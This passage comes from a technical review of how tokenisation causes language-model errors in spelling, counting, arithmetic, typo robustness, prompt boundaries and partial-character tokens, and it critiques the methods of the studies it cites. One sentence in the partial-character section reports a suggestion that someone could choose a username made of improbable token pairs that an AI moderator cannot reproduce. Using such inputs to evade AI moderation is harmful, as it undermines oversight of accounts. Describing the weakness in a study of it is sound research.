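In the first and third types, the spacing changes, so the text isn't strictly identical. Swaps of one token for another made up 72.2 per cent of the phantom edits by Gemma3-4B, and Ayoobi and colleagues attribute them mainly to tokens that differ only in a leading space. The brackets alone could produce such swaps. A word directly after an opening bracket has no space before it, so its token normally differs from the one for the same word in running text. If only one of the two texts has the brackets, an unchanged copy of the word will have a different ID. Many of these cases may therefore be ordinary failures to replace the word.

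Gemma3-4B used more tokens than the original in about 19.7 per cent of its phantom edits. These cases are more informative than the others, but they don't establish the researchers' explanation that the model treats a change of IDs as a successful replacement. The experiment chose output tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the model may have been copying the word and happened to pick a less likely split.

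Ayoobi and colleagues also prevented the models from using the tokens that had appeared in phantom edits. Phantom edits fell to about 0–5 per cent of trials, and most models also left fewer words unchanged in the ordinary way. The researchers take this as evidence that the models could have found a replacement but that equivalent tokens prevented them from doing so. However, banning tokens that spell the old word makes copying harder, whatever causes it. A useful comparison would be to ban the usual token in trials where the model had simply copied the word. If that produced just as many good replacements, the phantom edits would need no special explanation.

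### Several first tokens for one answer

An answer can have several accepted names that start with different tokens. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok et al., 2026) gives the example of Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow. The model assigned a probability of 0.244 to "Saint", 0.131 to "C" and 0.115 to "St", all of which begin accepted names. The accepted beginnings had a total probability of about 0.50, but the most probable single token was "Mos", at 0.312, so always picking the most probable token gave a wrong answer.

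"Saint" and "St" are different spellings, not different splits of the same text, but token size still matters. A model that wrote one letter at a time and gave each spelling the same probability as before would give "S" their combined probability of 0.359, and might well start correctly.

To measure how often this happens, Yeom and colleagues added up the probabilities of all first tokens that begin an accepted answer:

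$$P_{\text{mass}} = \sum_{v \in S} P(v \mid \text{question})$$

Here *S* is the set of those first tokens. The researchers tested nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models, with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 3,000 short factual questions each. This total was at least 0.2 in 16 to 47 per cent of the wrong answers, and that share rose with model size. They conclude that the models often had the correct answer available but did not output it.

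In about 80 per cent of these errors, the model started with an accepted token and then went wrong, as when it wrote "Adam Lambert" instead of "Adam Smith", so competition between several first tokens doesn't explain them. In such cases, the total probability of the accepted first tokens also overstates the probability the model gave the correct answer, since some of the probability of "Adam" is for other people called Adam. In only 3 to 10 per cent of all wrong answers did the model give accepted first tokens a probability of at least 0.2 but begin with a wrong one.

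Even within this small group, splitting is rarely decisive. In each of the nine models, the wrong token was more probable than all the accepted first tokens combined in more than half of the cases, so combining them would still leave it ahead. The median ratio of the wrong token's probability to the combined probability was 1.13 in the smallest models, 1.45 in Llama-3.1-70B and 1.65 in Qwen2.5-72B. In the two largest models, a single token typically held at least 99 per cent of the probability of the correct answer, so the other accepted tokens added almost nothing. Yeom and colleagues attribute these failures to instruction tuning, which concentrates probability on one token whether it is right or wrong.

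One comparison in the paper overstates the importance of splitting. In Qwen3.5-9B, the most probable accepted token had an average probability of 0.26 when the model began with a wrong token and 0.78 when it answered correctly. The appendix gives the total probability of the correct answer in these groups as about 0.26 and 0.79, so the difference in total probability accounts for nearly all of the gap. These figures contradict the main text, which describes the total as the same in both groups and only more spread out in the first.

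The researchers also tried to correct wrong first tokens by grouping the 50 most probable tokens according to the answer each begins and choosing the most probable group. This corrected 2.4 per cent of the wrong first tokens in Llama-3.1-70B and 1.8 per cent in Qwen2.5-72B, or about six of the two models' 3,567 wrong answers. In the base versions, it corrected 5.7 and 6.7 per cent.

### Typing errors

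A typing error changes the letters and usually the tokens too, so either could be responsible for a drop in accuracy. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, argue that the main cause is fragmentation, the splitting of a misspelled word into unusual pieces. In 10 per cent of the words in a prompt, they replaced letters with those on neighbouring keys or swapped adjacent letters. Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.5 to 70.6 per cent with wrong keys and to 56.9 per cent with swapped letters. Adding filler words such as "um" made almost no difference (84.0 per cent).

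Larger models had the same problem. GPT-5.4's average score on four benchmarks fell from 90.8 to 81.5 per cent with wrong keys, and from 90.5 to 75.8 per cent when its reasoning mode was on.

The researchers compared typing errors with harmless extra words on 500 GSM8K problems, using Llama-3.1-8B, to rule out longer prompts as the cause. With the same number of tokens, accuracy was 66.2 per cent with extra words, 64.2 per cent with wrong keys and 68.2 per cent with swapped letters. The two-point gap between extra words and wrong keys is small for 500 problems, and swaps did less harm than extra words even though they changed the tokens about as much as wrong keys did. The control also doesn't reproduce the main result, in which the same model's accuracy fell 18 points with wrong keys and 28 points with swaps at the same error rate.

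Zhu and colleagues' comparison of several kinds of error is better evidence on fragmentation, and it counts against a simple version of their explanation. The results below are for Llama-3.3-70B on a sample of 100 GSM8K questions.

| Change to the text | Words changed | Fragmentation score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | 95% |
| Words that sound alike | 20% | 0 | 94% |
| Wrong keys | 10% | 0.035 | 90% |
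| Swapped letters | 10% | 0.048 | 79% |
| Scanning errors | 10% | 0.061 | 91% |
| Scanning errors | 20% | 0.154 | 93% |

Scanning errors, in which software confuses characters that look alike, fragmented the text most but did little harm. Zhu and colleagues explain that fragmentation is necessary but not sufficient for harm, and that it also matters whether the model has seen the resulting pieces before. This explanation may be right, but the table is not evidence for it because the score doesn't measure how familiar the pieces are.

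Typing errors may also lower accuracy by changing the numbers in a problem. When swapped characters affected a number in a GSM8K problem, answers that had been correct became wrong 77 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent when no number was affected. A swap that turns 48 into 84 leaves a valid problem with a different answer. A person would get it wrong too, and no tokeniser could recover the original number. Changed numbers can't explain all the lost accuracy, since typing errors also lowered accuracy on everyday reasoning questions that contain few numbers.

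Some of the interventions restore information that the typing error destroyed. Zhu and colleagues recovered full accuracy by giving the model the token IDs of the clean text, but those IDs also encode the correct spelling. They recovered 45 to 71 per cent of the loss in three of four models by restoring the clean embeddings and attention pattern together, which also restores information about the correct spelling. To separate the effect of the misspelling from the effect of the unusual tokens, an experiment would have to keep the correct spelling and change only how the text is split into tokens.

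Resplitting changes a text's tokens but keeps its letters, and the experiments suggest that the letters matter more than how they are split. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, randomly splitting the whole prompt lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K by 11.7 points. In Zhu and colleagues' main test, typing errors in a tenth of the words lowered the same model's score by 18 to 28 points. On PIQA, a benchmark of everyday physical reasoning, random splits lowered the score by 12.6 points and typing errors by 13 to 17, even though the errors affected far fewer words. The two studies used different prompts, so the exact figures aren't comparable. On HumanEval, resplitting did more harm than typos, but the typos were only in the task description.

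### How closely a model depends on the split

An instruction-tuned model can keep 73 to 93 per cent of its score when nearly every word of an English prompt is split in an unusual way, so one unusual split among hundreds of ordinary tokens should seldom change the answer. The likely exceptions are borderline problems and questions that depend on the affected word. A further test by Zhu and colleagues, which produced unusual tokens by swapping letters, supports this. The score fell by 21.0 points when the swapped letters were in the part of a maths problem needed for the answer, but by only 2.5 points when they were in an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

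This tolerance of unusual splits doesn't extend to tokens with bad vectors. Random splits consist largely of short, common tokens that occur in many words and so have had plenty of training. A model that understands " cat" as a space, "c" and "at" can combine well-trained tokens into a word. With a glitch token, the model has no such parts to combine, which is why replacing it with other tokens that spell the same text can help. Base models tolerate unusual splits less well, as do models working in languages with less training text. Changing the tokeniser after training alters how ordinary text is split, so it is riskier in these cases.

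## Characters and prompts cut off inside a token

An instruction-tuned model can usually read a word split into unusual tokens, but continuing a word from the middle of a token is much harder. In *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time*, Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2025) prompted OLMo2-1B with "Hello wor", and the model gave the obvious continuation, "ld", a probability of about 0.05 per cent. When the prompt was only "Hello", the model gave " world" a probability of 3 per cent, 60 times as high, even though the shorter prompt contains less information.

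OLMo2's vocabulary has a single token for " world", including the space. The longer prompt reaches the model as "Hello" and " wor", but the tokeniser never puts "ld" after " wor", because it would use the " world" token instead. The model has therefore learned from its training text that "ld" does not come next. Researchers call this the prompt boundary problem or the partial token problem.

### Why more training does not help

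*Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (Phan, Havasi and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates the problem with a language simple enough to solve exactly. Its texts contain only the letters A and B. The next letter is an A with probability *p* after an A, and with probability *q* after a B. The vocabulary is A, B and AA. The tokeniser reads from left to right and always takes the longest token that fits, so it splits ABAAAB into A·B·AA·A·B.

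A perfectly trained model would give these probabilities for the next token:

| Last token | AA next | A next | B next |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | *p*² | *p*(1 − *p*) | 1 − *p* |
| A | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | *qp* | *q*(1 − *p*) | 1 − *q* |

The two tokens that start with A have a total probability of *p* after AA and *q* after B, both of which are correct. After a lone A, however, the next token is always B, because the tokeniser would have merged two As into AA. If *p* is 0.9 and a user types "BA", the next letter should be A nine times out of ten, but the model gives B a probability of 1.

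More data or a larger model would not change this, because the model is right about the token A, but the user was asking about the letter A. In the training text, the token also indicates that the next letter is not an A. At the end of an unfinished prompt, the token may be there only because the user stopped typing, so the next letter could still be an A.

Phan and colleagues prove that a perfectly trained model gives zero probability to any continuation that would change how the tokeniser splits the prompt. They also trained a small GPT-2-style model with an eight-token vocabulary on text made of the letters A and B, in which each letter depends on the previous three. The model's direct predictions were far from the true probabilities, and some were zero. A correction that needed no further training recovered the true probabilities.

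Real models don't reach the theoretical limit, as the small but non-zero probability of "ld" shows. But better training on ordinary text could, in principle, bring a model closer to that limit and make the problem worse.

### Which prompts end inside a token

The most familiar case is a space at the end of a prompt. *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues, 2024) tests GPT-2 with the prompt "In the kingdom of the blind, the". The model gave " one" a probability of 0.98 and completed the proverb with "one-eyed man is king". When a space was added to the end of the prompt, the probability of "one" fell to 0.0000005, and GPT-2 wrote about "ills of the world". The added space became a separate token, which "one" rarely follows in the training text because a space before "one" is nearly always part of the token " one".

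English speakers can mostly avoid the problem by ending the prompt with a complete word and no trailing space. This doesn't work in Chinese or Japanese, which have no spaces between words and whose tokens can contain more than one word. For example, 都是 ("are all") can be a single token, so a prompt that ends with the complete word 都 ("all") can end inside a token.

Similar errors can occur in program code, for example when a code editor requests a completion while the programmer is halfway through a name such as ".getElementById", which can be a single token. *Are you going to finish that?* (2026) gives an example in which a model fails to write a colon after a closing bracket because the two symbols together form one token. It also shows models failing to repeat a text when the prompt ends at a word boundary but inside a token.

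To measure the effect, Hayase and colleagues cut documents at random points and had models predict the next character. For OLMo2-1B on 100,000 English documents, the average loss corresponded to a probability of about 0.8 per cent for the correct character. A method that corrects for the boundary raised this to about 55 per cent. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base on Chinese text, it raised the figure from about 2 to about 9 per cent. Probabilities are lower in Chinese even for good predictions, because the language has thousands of characters.

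The correction leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the boundary must have caused most of the extra loss. But random cuts exaggerate how often users run into the problem. About 80 per cent of such cuts in English fall inside a word, where few people would stop typing. Chat services also usually put a marker between the user's message and the answer, so the model doesn't have to complete the user's last token. The risk is greater in code completion, base models, and software that writes the start of an answer or forces it into a fixed format.

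### Backing up one token

In 2023, Lundberg and Ribeiro proposed a simple remedy called token healing. The software tokenises the prompt, removes the last token, and restricts the model's next token to those that begin with the removed text. Generation then continues normally.

In the proverb example, the last token is the space. Once the software removes it, the model can choose any token that starts with a space, and " one" is again the most likely. Token healing also solves the "BA" example exactly. The software removes A, and the model chooses between AA, with probability *qp*, and A, with probability *q*(1 − *p*). The share of AA is *p*, the true chance that another A follows.

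Removing only the last token is not always enough. GPT-2's tokeniser splits "Hello, worl" into "Hello", a comma, " wor" and "l". If the software removes only "l", the model still has to continue from " wor". The most likely token that starts with "l" is then "l" itself, which restores the original prompt, and GPT-2 continues it as "Hello, worlwide". Some later methods remove several tokens.

### Computing exact probabilities

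The reliable solution is to consider every way in which the model could have produced a text that starts with the prompt. For a prompt *s* and a possible next character *c*,

$$P(c \mid s)=\frac{P(\text{text begins with } sc)}{P(\text{text begins with } s)}$$

To find each of these probabilities, Vieira and colleagues list the token sequences that cover the string, allowing only the last token to extend beyond it. They then add up the probabilities the model gives those sequences. For "Hello, worl", the sequence "Hello", ",", " world" has 98.2 per cent of the total. The next letter is therefore almost certainly "d", even though it was very unlikely when the tokeniser split the prompt.

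Listing every possible token sequence is difficult because the number of sequences can grow exponentially with the length of the prompt. Hayase and colleagues estimate that a full list for a 100-character prompt would require the model to process about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens, compared with 23.5 for the prompt alone. Vieira and colleagues keep only the most probable sequences as they move through the text, and report that this gives accurate estimates for four models at reasonable speed.

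Hayase and colleagues instead discard every non-canonical sequence. With BPE, a sequence is canonical if each pair of neighbouring tokens is canonical, so the check is fast. The tokeniser also needs to look only a limited distance ahead to decide on a token, so the remaining sequences are identical until near the end of the prompt, where they branch. The software adds up the probabilities of the branches that lead to each possible next byte. The method adds an average of 0.72 tokens to the computation, or about 3 per cent for a 100-character prompt.

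A system needs to do this only once per prompt, because the model can generate ordinary tokens after the system has chosen a branch. Generating a whole answer byte by byte is much slower. The extra computation is roughly proportional to the number of bytes per token, about 4.5 in English.

The next table compares the methods at predicting a single character, using OLMo2-1B for English and Qwen3-1.7B-Base for Chinese. It also shows the average number of extra tokens the model has to process with each method.

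| Method | English accuracy | English cost | Chinese accuracy | Chinese cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 29.5% | 0 | 32.8% | 0 |
| Back up one token | 71.6% | 0.43 | 49.2% | 1.82 |
| Back up two tokens | 76.3% | 0.53 | 49.6% | 2.98 |
| Back up four tokens | 75.4% | 1.08 | 49.0% | 5.30 |
| Exact method | 81.6% | 1.72 | 52.7% | 1.60 |

Backing up one token closes about four fifths of the accuracy gap between no correction and the exact method in both languages. Backing up four tokens is slightly worse than backing up two. Hayase and colleagues think this is because the model often regenerates the removed text as a non-standard sequence of tokens. In Chinese, the exact method is the most accurate correction and uses the least compute.

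*Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan et al., 2025) reports that its exact method improved performance by 18 per cent on benchmarks in which a model fills a gap in a program, and that it consistently did better than token healing.

"Exact" here means faithful to the model's own predictions, so none of these methods adds information the model lacks. The methods of Hayase and Phan assume that the model gives non-canonical sequences almost no probability, whereas Vieira and colleagues can include those sequences.

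### Unlikely pairs of partial-character tokens

A token boundary can also fall inside a single character. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) found between 1,222 and 2,956 partial-character tokens in each of five vocabularies. They suspected that models learn to interpret such a token mainly from its usual neighbours and fail when it appears beside an unfamiliar one.

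To test this, Jang and colleagues paired a token that ends partway through a character with one that begins with the missing bytes. In one example, the first token contains サー and the bytes E3 83, and the second contains the byte 9F and the character 能. Together the three bytes form ミ, so the text is サーミ能. They kept a pair only if the tokeniser would split the resulting text into exactly those two tokens. They also required the text to mix writing systems, which makes it unlikely to have occurred in training.

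Poor training of the individual tokens could have caused the same failures, so the researchers ranked the tokens in each vocabulary with Land and Bartolo's indicators and used only the better-trained half. For comparison, they replaced both tokens in each pair with complete tokens of nearly the same rank.

Each model received four prompts designed to make it repeat the text, such as a direct instruction or a question about what the text meant. A pair counted as a failure only if the model did not repeat it in response to any of the four prompts. In a further test, the researchers tokenised サー, ミ and 能 separately and joined the results, which kept the characters the same but ensured that no token crossed a character boundary.

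| Model | Pairs of partial-character tokens | Pairs of complete tokens | Same text as the partial pairs, split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% failed | 0% | 5% |
| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

The mixed-script texts may fail more often than complete tokens simply because they are harder to repeat. Splitting the same text differently can rule this out. In Llama and Mistral Nemo, at least 90 per cent of the failures disappeared with the new split. This is strong evidence that the original tokens caused them, especially as the new split was non-canonical and required the model to reproduce more tokens. In EXAONE, half the texts still failed, so their content or rarity probably accounts for much of the problem.

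Command R did slightly worse with the new split, and Jang and colleagues couldn't determine why. Of the 100 pairs tested in Command R, 81 combined Hebrew and Korean. To check whether this combination was the cause, they tested 38 such pairs in Llama 3.1. The new split reduced failures from 32 to 20, so the combination alone doesn't explain Command R's result. But the remaining failure rate, about 53 per cent, is far above the 5 per cent in Llama's main test. Llama has no Hebrew tokens in the better-trained half of its vocabulary, so poor training may explain some of the difference.

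The new split removes both the partial-character tokens and their unfamiliar pairing, so the experiment doesn't show which matters more. If a model could repeat the same tokens next to the tokens they usually appear with, the pairing would be the more likely cause.

Ordinary text would rarely contain these pairs, since the researchers looked for improbable ones, but someone could use them deliberately. Jang and colleagues suggest that a person might choose a username an AI moderator can't reproduce, to prevent it from acting against the account.

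Partial-character tokens also create a problem when a model writes. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that a byte-level tokeniser with fewer tokens than there are Unicode characters must either leave some characters out or allow invalid byte sequences. The proof does not show how often a trained model produces such sequences. The paper also shows that converting tokens to text one at a time can give a different result from converting them together. For example, サーミ能 is encoded as two tokens that split ミ, and neither half of ミ is readable alone. Software that displays an answer as it arrives can therefore show damaged characters even when the model's complete output is correct.

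### Chinese characters that share a token

The bytes inside a character can also carry useful information. Chinese characters contain components called semantic radicals, which often hint at the character's meaning. For example, the characters for "tea" (茶) and "stem" (茎) both contain the grass radical. The designers of the character encoding sorted characters by radical, so those with the same radical often begin with the same bytes. "Tea" is E8 8C B6 and "stem" is E8 8C 8E. GPT-4's tokeniser splits each character into two tokens, and the first, E8 8C, is the same for both.

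Haslett (2025), in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, asked whether models rely on these shared tokens even when they are misleading. Two random characters have the same radical about 2 per cent of the time. For characters with the same first token, this rises to 70 per cent in GPT-4, 92 per cent in Llama 3 and 94 per cent in GPT-4o. A shared first token therefore usually, but not always, indicates a shared radical. In Llama 3, "camel" (骆) has the same first token as "skeleton" (骷), which has a different radical. But "camel" has a different first token from 驮, an animal's load, although both contain the horse radical.

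Haslett compared each character with four others, one for each combination of same or different radical and same or different first token. The four had similar frequencies. There were 1,286 such sets for GPT-4, 130 for GPT-4o and 204 for Llama 3.1 70B. The models judged whether two characters had the same radical and rated the similarity of their meanings from 1 to 5. In another task, they picked the odd one out of five characters. The table gives the effect of a shared first token after adjusting for whether the radical was the same and for an independent measure of similarity in meaning.

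| Model | Chance of answering "same radical" | Similarity rating | Chance of being picked as the odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +22 points | +0.59 | −29 points |
| GPT-4o | +54 points | +0.26 | −46 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +43 points | +0.74 | −43 points |

The question of whether two characters share a radical has a correct answer, so it gives the clearest evidence of error. GPT-4o and Llama answered "yes" more often when two characters shared only a token than when they shared only a radical. Their larger vocabularies have single tokens for most common characters, so their test sets contained rarer characters than GPT-4's. The result therefore doesn't show that they are more easily misled than GPT-4.

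In Haslett's next experiment, larger tokens didn't solve the problem. When two characters had the same radical and each consisted of three single-byte tokens, GPT-4 recognised the shared radical with an average probability of 98.6 per cent, compared with 21.9 per cent when each character was a single token. For GPT-4o, the averages were 99.9 and 43.2 per cent, though the first was based on only 17 pairs.

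Part of this advantage may come from a shortcut. Three-token characters with the same radical almost always begin with the same byte, so a model could answer "yes" for that reason alone. Haslett accepts this and argues that whole-character tokens hide such clues. But the two groups also contain different characters, whereas Jang and colleagues split the same character in two ways. Their test could be run on an open model such as Llama 3 and would show more directly how much the split matters.

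Haslett also tested suffixes in 12 European languages, asking models to pick the odd one out of five words. In one English example, "fermenting", "professing", "captioning" and "enveloping" all end with the token "ing", while "whimpering" ends with "pering". GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked the word with the different final token 34 per cent of the time, and Llama did so 26 per cent of the time. When the fifth word also ended with the shared token, all three models picked it about 20 per cent of the time, as expected by chance.

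All five words in these groups have the same suffix and part of speech, so none is clearly the odd one out. The token may influence the choice only because the model has no better reason to prefer one word. When the fifth word had a different suffix, GPT-4 and GPT-4o picked it more than 90 per cent of the time, which suggests that a difference in suffix usually outweighs the effect of the tokens.

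## Spelling, counting and arithmetic tests

Large language models are well known for miscounting the r's in "strawberry". For a long time, even the largest ones answered two instead of three. The word's tokens are common and complete, but a model can learn what a token means without learning its spelling.

Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026) show in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* that GPT-4's tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry". To count the r's without writing the word out, a model has to recall that "str" contains one, "aw" none and "berry" two, and add these numbers. *State Stream Transformer (SST)* (2025) gives a different split, "st", "raw" and "berry", with zero, one and two r's. Capital letters and punctuation also change the tokens. Rabe and colleagues counted 22 different tokens in 16 variants of the word, so a model has to learn much the same spelling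 several times.

*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, attributes the error to the fact that the model never receives the word as a sequence of letters. This is true of the input, but the model may still have learned about spelling from its training text. A token always has the same spelling, and the text contains many clues to it, such as typing errors and related words that the tokeniser splits differently.

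### How much spelling a model knows

Researchers can look for knowledge of spelling with a probe, a small separate network trained to predict something from a model's vectors. *Models In a Spelling Bee* (Itzhak and Levy, 2021) introduced a probe trained to spell out a token from its embedding alone. According to *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025), this early work showed that embeddings retain some information about spelling. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022) also found information about individual letters in embeddings, and attributed it to the varied ways tokenisers split related strings.

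More recent models can spell most of their tokens. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, tested tokens that begin a word and have at least five lower-case letters. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4 per cent of them correctly, but Amber-6.7B, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled only 58.9 per cent correctly.

Hiraoka and Inui could recover less of a token's spelling from its embedding alone. They trained a separate probe for each of the first five letters. In the three models with large vocabularies, the probe identified the first letter more than 80 per cent of the time, but accuracy fell with each later letter. In Amber, accuracy was low even for the first letter. They also probed the layers while the models were spelling. Accuracy for later letters rose sharply about halfway through Llama 3's layers. In three of the four models, the rise came at the layer where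 attention to the token being spelled was highest.

Hiraoka and Inui conclude that embeddings don't fully encode spelling and that the later layers reconstruct it. Their comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference between embeddings and later layers, because the layer probes worked on prompts that already contained the earlier letters. After "t o k e", the next letter of "token" is easy to guess. In the last layers, the probe may also be detecting the letter the model is about to output. Still, the embedding doesn't need to contain the whole spelling if later layers can supply the letters.

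In *SubTokenTest*, Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) trained probes to predict how often each letter occurs in a string, using the vector at the string's last token in Qwen2.5-7B. The probes' accuracy rose steeply within the first two or three layers and far exceeded that of probes trained on shuffled answers. It was higher for ordinary words than for misspelled ones, and lowest for random letters. Yet the same model got every problem wrong in several of the benchmark's letter tasks, so a model can hold information about letters and still fail to use it.

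### Adding the spelling to the embedding

A more direct test is to give a model the spelling and see whether its answers improve. Rabe and colleagues trained two versions of a model with about 900 million parameters on the same text in the same order, using GPT-4's tokeniser for both. In one version, each token's embedding also included learned vectors for the token's first 16 bytes.

The added spelling raised accuracy at counting a given letter from 12.6 to 27.4 per cent, and at naming the letter in a given position from 10.3 to 16.2 per cent. Both versions used the same tokens and training text, so this is good evidence that missing spelling information caused some of the errors. Neither version could write a word backwards, and both usually wrote it forwards instead.

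Even the better counting score is poor. The words had 4 to 10 letters, so nearly all the correct answers must have been 0, 1, 2 or 3. A model that always gave the most common answer would be right at least about a quarter of the time. Both models were small and had far less training than commercial ones, which have more opportunity to learn spelling from text.

The added vectors also slightly improved prediction of ordinary text, but most of that gain didn't depend on correct spelling. When Rabe and colleagues gave each token the spelling of another token chosen at random, nearly three quarters of the improvement remained.

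### Counting letters and finding them

*Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) reports a significant failure rate for GPT-4o when counting the r's in 7,790 words. Uzan and Pinter tested GPT-4o and six other models on a much larger set of English strings of 4 to 10 characters. Their prompt asked for only a number, so the models couldn't write out the letters first.

| Task | Average of seven models | GPT-4o |
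|---|---|---|
| Count a given letter | 77.3% | 89.5% |
| Count the different letters | 48.0% | 65.5% |
| Give the position of a letter's first occurrence | 43.6% | 64.7% |
| Give the position of a letter's last occurrence | 32.4% | 63.1% |

The scores for counting a given letter may partly reflect guessing. Mistral 7B beat the much larger Llama 3.3 70B by ten points, and its accuracy fell steeply as the true count rose. A model that usually answered "1" would produce this pattern.

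Uzan and Pinter found little connection between errors in counting a letter and the number of tokens in the word. The average correlation between the number of tokens and a correct answer was −0.05, compared with −0.21 for the word's length and −0.31 for the true count. Finding a letter's position depended more on the tokens. For GPT-4o, the best predictor of an error was the length of the token that contained the letter, with correlations of about −0.25. Across all seven models, however, the letter's position was a better predictor in the first-occurrence task. Token length and position are hard to separate because a letter can only be far into a token if the token is long.

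Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, attribute more of the errors to tokenisation. They tested eight open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on English words and on random strings of matching lengths. Performance on the two differed by a statistically significant amount in only 25 of 197 comparisons, but random strings were easier in 23 of those 25. Tokens averaged 3.2 characters in the English words and 1.9 in the random strings, so shorter tokens may make it easier to work with individual letters.

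The other main evidence is less convincing. When models gave the length of an English word without step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7 per cent for words with one token to 46.2 per cent for words with six or more. But words with more tokens are usually longer, and longer words are harder to count in any form. Models did better on random strings than on English words at every number of tokens, perhaps only because a random string with four tokens is usually shorter than an English word with four. Comparing words of equal length that have different numbers of tokens would be more informative. The high score for single-token words, based on 44 words, also shows that a model can give a word's length correctly when the input contains no separate letters.

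Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects in these models. For words with six or more tokens, accuracy with reasoning was 75 per cent. Reasoning helped Qwen3.6-27B recognise palindromes when the prompt had no examples, but with four worked examples, its accuracy was lower with reasoning (88.6 per cent) than without it (95.2 per cent). No model did well at extracting the text between two character positions in a document of several hundred words, and the best score with four examples was 6.75 per cent.

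Leading chatbots now answer the original "strawberry" question correctly, but in November 2025 Rabe and colleagues got wrong answers from ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini by changing the question slightly, for example by adding an r to the word. They suspect that developers have trained recent models on the original question. Their screenshots are a small, selected sample, so we can't tell from them how often such errors occur.

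### Letter tasks with a practical use

Hou and colleagues' SubTokenTest has 1,700 problems across ten tasks that people might give a model in practice, such as masking part of a phone number or reading a game board drawn in text. They kept the logic simple so that most of the difficulty would lie in reading and writing individual characters. The table shows results for two models without extended reasoning, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, and two with it, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1.

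| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show a word as someone types it, letter by letter | 90% | 99% | 86% | 95% |
| Rebuild a text from a log of keystrokes | 0% | 100% | 0% | 94% |
| Encode and decode ciphers | 25% | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| Convert DNA, RNA and protein sequences | 32% | 97% | 77% | 85% |
| Restore text with look-alike characters | 79% | 91% | 70% | 77% |
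| Mask parts of phone, card and ID numbers | 59% | 98% | 54% | 96% |
| Align the columns of a table | 21% | 36% | 41% | 24% |
| Read a tree diagram drawn in text | 43% | 96% | 78% | 95% |
| Read a map from the game Sokoban | 48% | 98% | 79% | 99% |
| Find five in a row on a board's diagonals | 34% | 94% | 30% | 81% |
| Find the differences between two text pictures | 4% | 98% | 7% | 97% |

The last row gives F1 scores, which fall when a model misses a difference or reports a false one.

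The reasoning models did much better on most tasks, often by writing the characters out one at a time. GPT-5 differs from GPT-4 in many other ways, so a comparison within one model is more reliable. Raising the reasoning setting of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high increased its score from 42 to 97 per cent on diagonals and from 58 to 95 per cent on text pictures. The problem's tokens were the same in both settings, so they must have contained enough information for the right answer, and the difficulty lay in extracting it.

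Extracting it takes a lot of computation. GPT-5 used an average of 11,618 tokens on each board problem, compared with 472 for GPT-4. Extended reasoning gave little benefit in small models. Qwen2.5-7B and a reasoning model based on it both failed every cipher, biological-sequence, text-restoration and masking problem.

Hou and colleagues attribute the errors to tokenisation and overlong reasoning. For example, when several neighbouring stones on a game board shared a token, DeepSeek-V3 misread their positions. In overlong reasoning, a model keeps checking a simple step and ends up with a worse answer. In one picture comparison, a model found a real difference, later decided the two characters were the same, and left the difference out of its answer.

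The two causes can overlap. In another example, a model kept recounting a row of 15 characters because it sometimes got 16. It eventually dropped the last character and reported that no one had won, although Black had. Hou and colleagues classify this as overlong reasoning, but the model was having trouble counting the length of a string, which tokens obscure. The researchers illustrate both causes with individual cases, which can't show how common each one is.

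To study overlong reasoning directly, the researchers made a 7-billion-parameter model reason about biological sequences for a fixed number of tokens. Its score peaked at about 2,048 tokens and then fell. However, they extended the reasoning by inserting a word such as "Wait" whenever the model tried to stop, which may have led it to doubt correct answers.

### Two ways to cut a number

Numbers have a similar problem if a token can hold several digits. The tokeniser of GPT-4o and GPT-5 splits numbers into groups of three from the left, so 1234567 becomes 123, 456 and 7. People group digits from the right when they write 1,234,567. The table shows both groupings for the sum 1234567 + 98765 = 1333332, with a dot between tokens.

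| Direction | First number | Second number | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the left | 123·456·7 | 987·65 | 133·333·2 |
| From the right | 1·234·567 | 98·765 | 1·333·332 |

When the tokeniser cuts from the right, the last token of every long number holds its hundreds, tens and units. To add 234,567 and 98,765, a model can add 567 and 765 to get 1,332, write 332 and carry 1. It can then add 234, 98 and the carried 1 to get 333.

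When the tokeniser cuts from the left, a token's place value depends on the length of the whole number. Here 123 is in units of ten thousand and 987 in units of one hundred, so the first tokens can't be added directly. The model has to work out how long each number is and combine digits from different tokens. Cutting from the left and cutting from the right give the same tokens only if the number of digits is divisible by three, as in 123·456.

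In 2024, Singh and Strouse found that GPT-4 added more accurately when separators forced the tokeniser to group digits from the right. They also found that its errors depended more on the position of a digit than on the difficulty of the problem.

### Adding numbers of up to 100 digits

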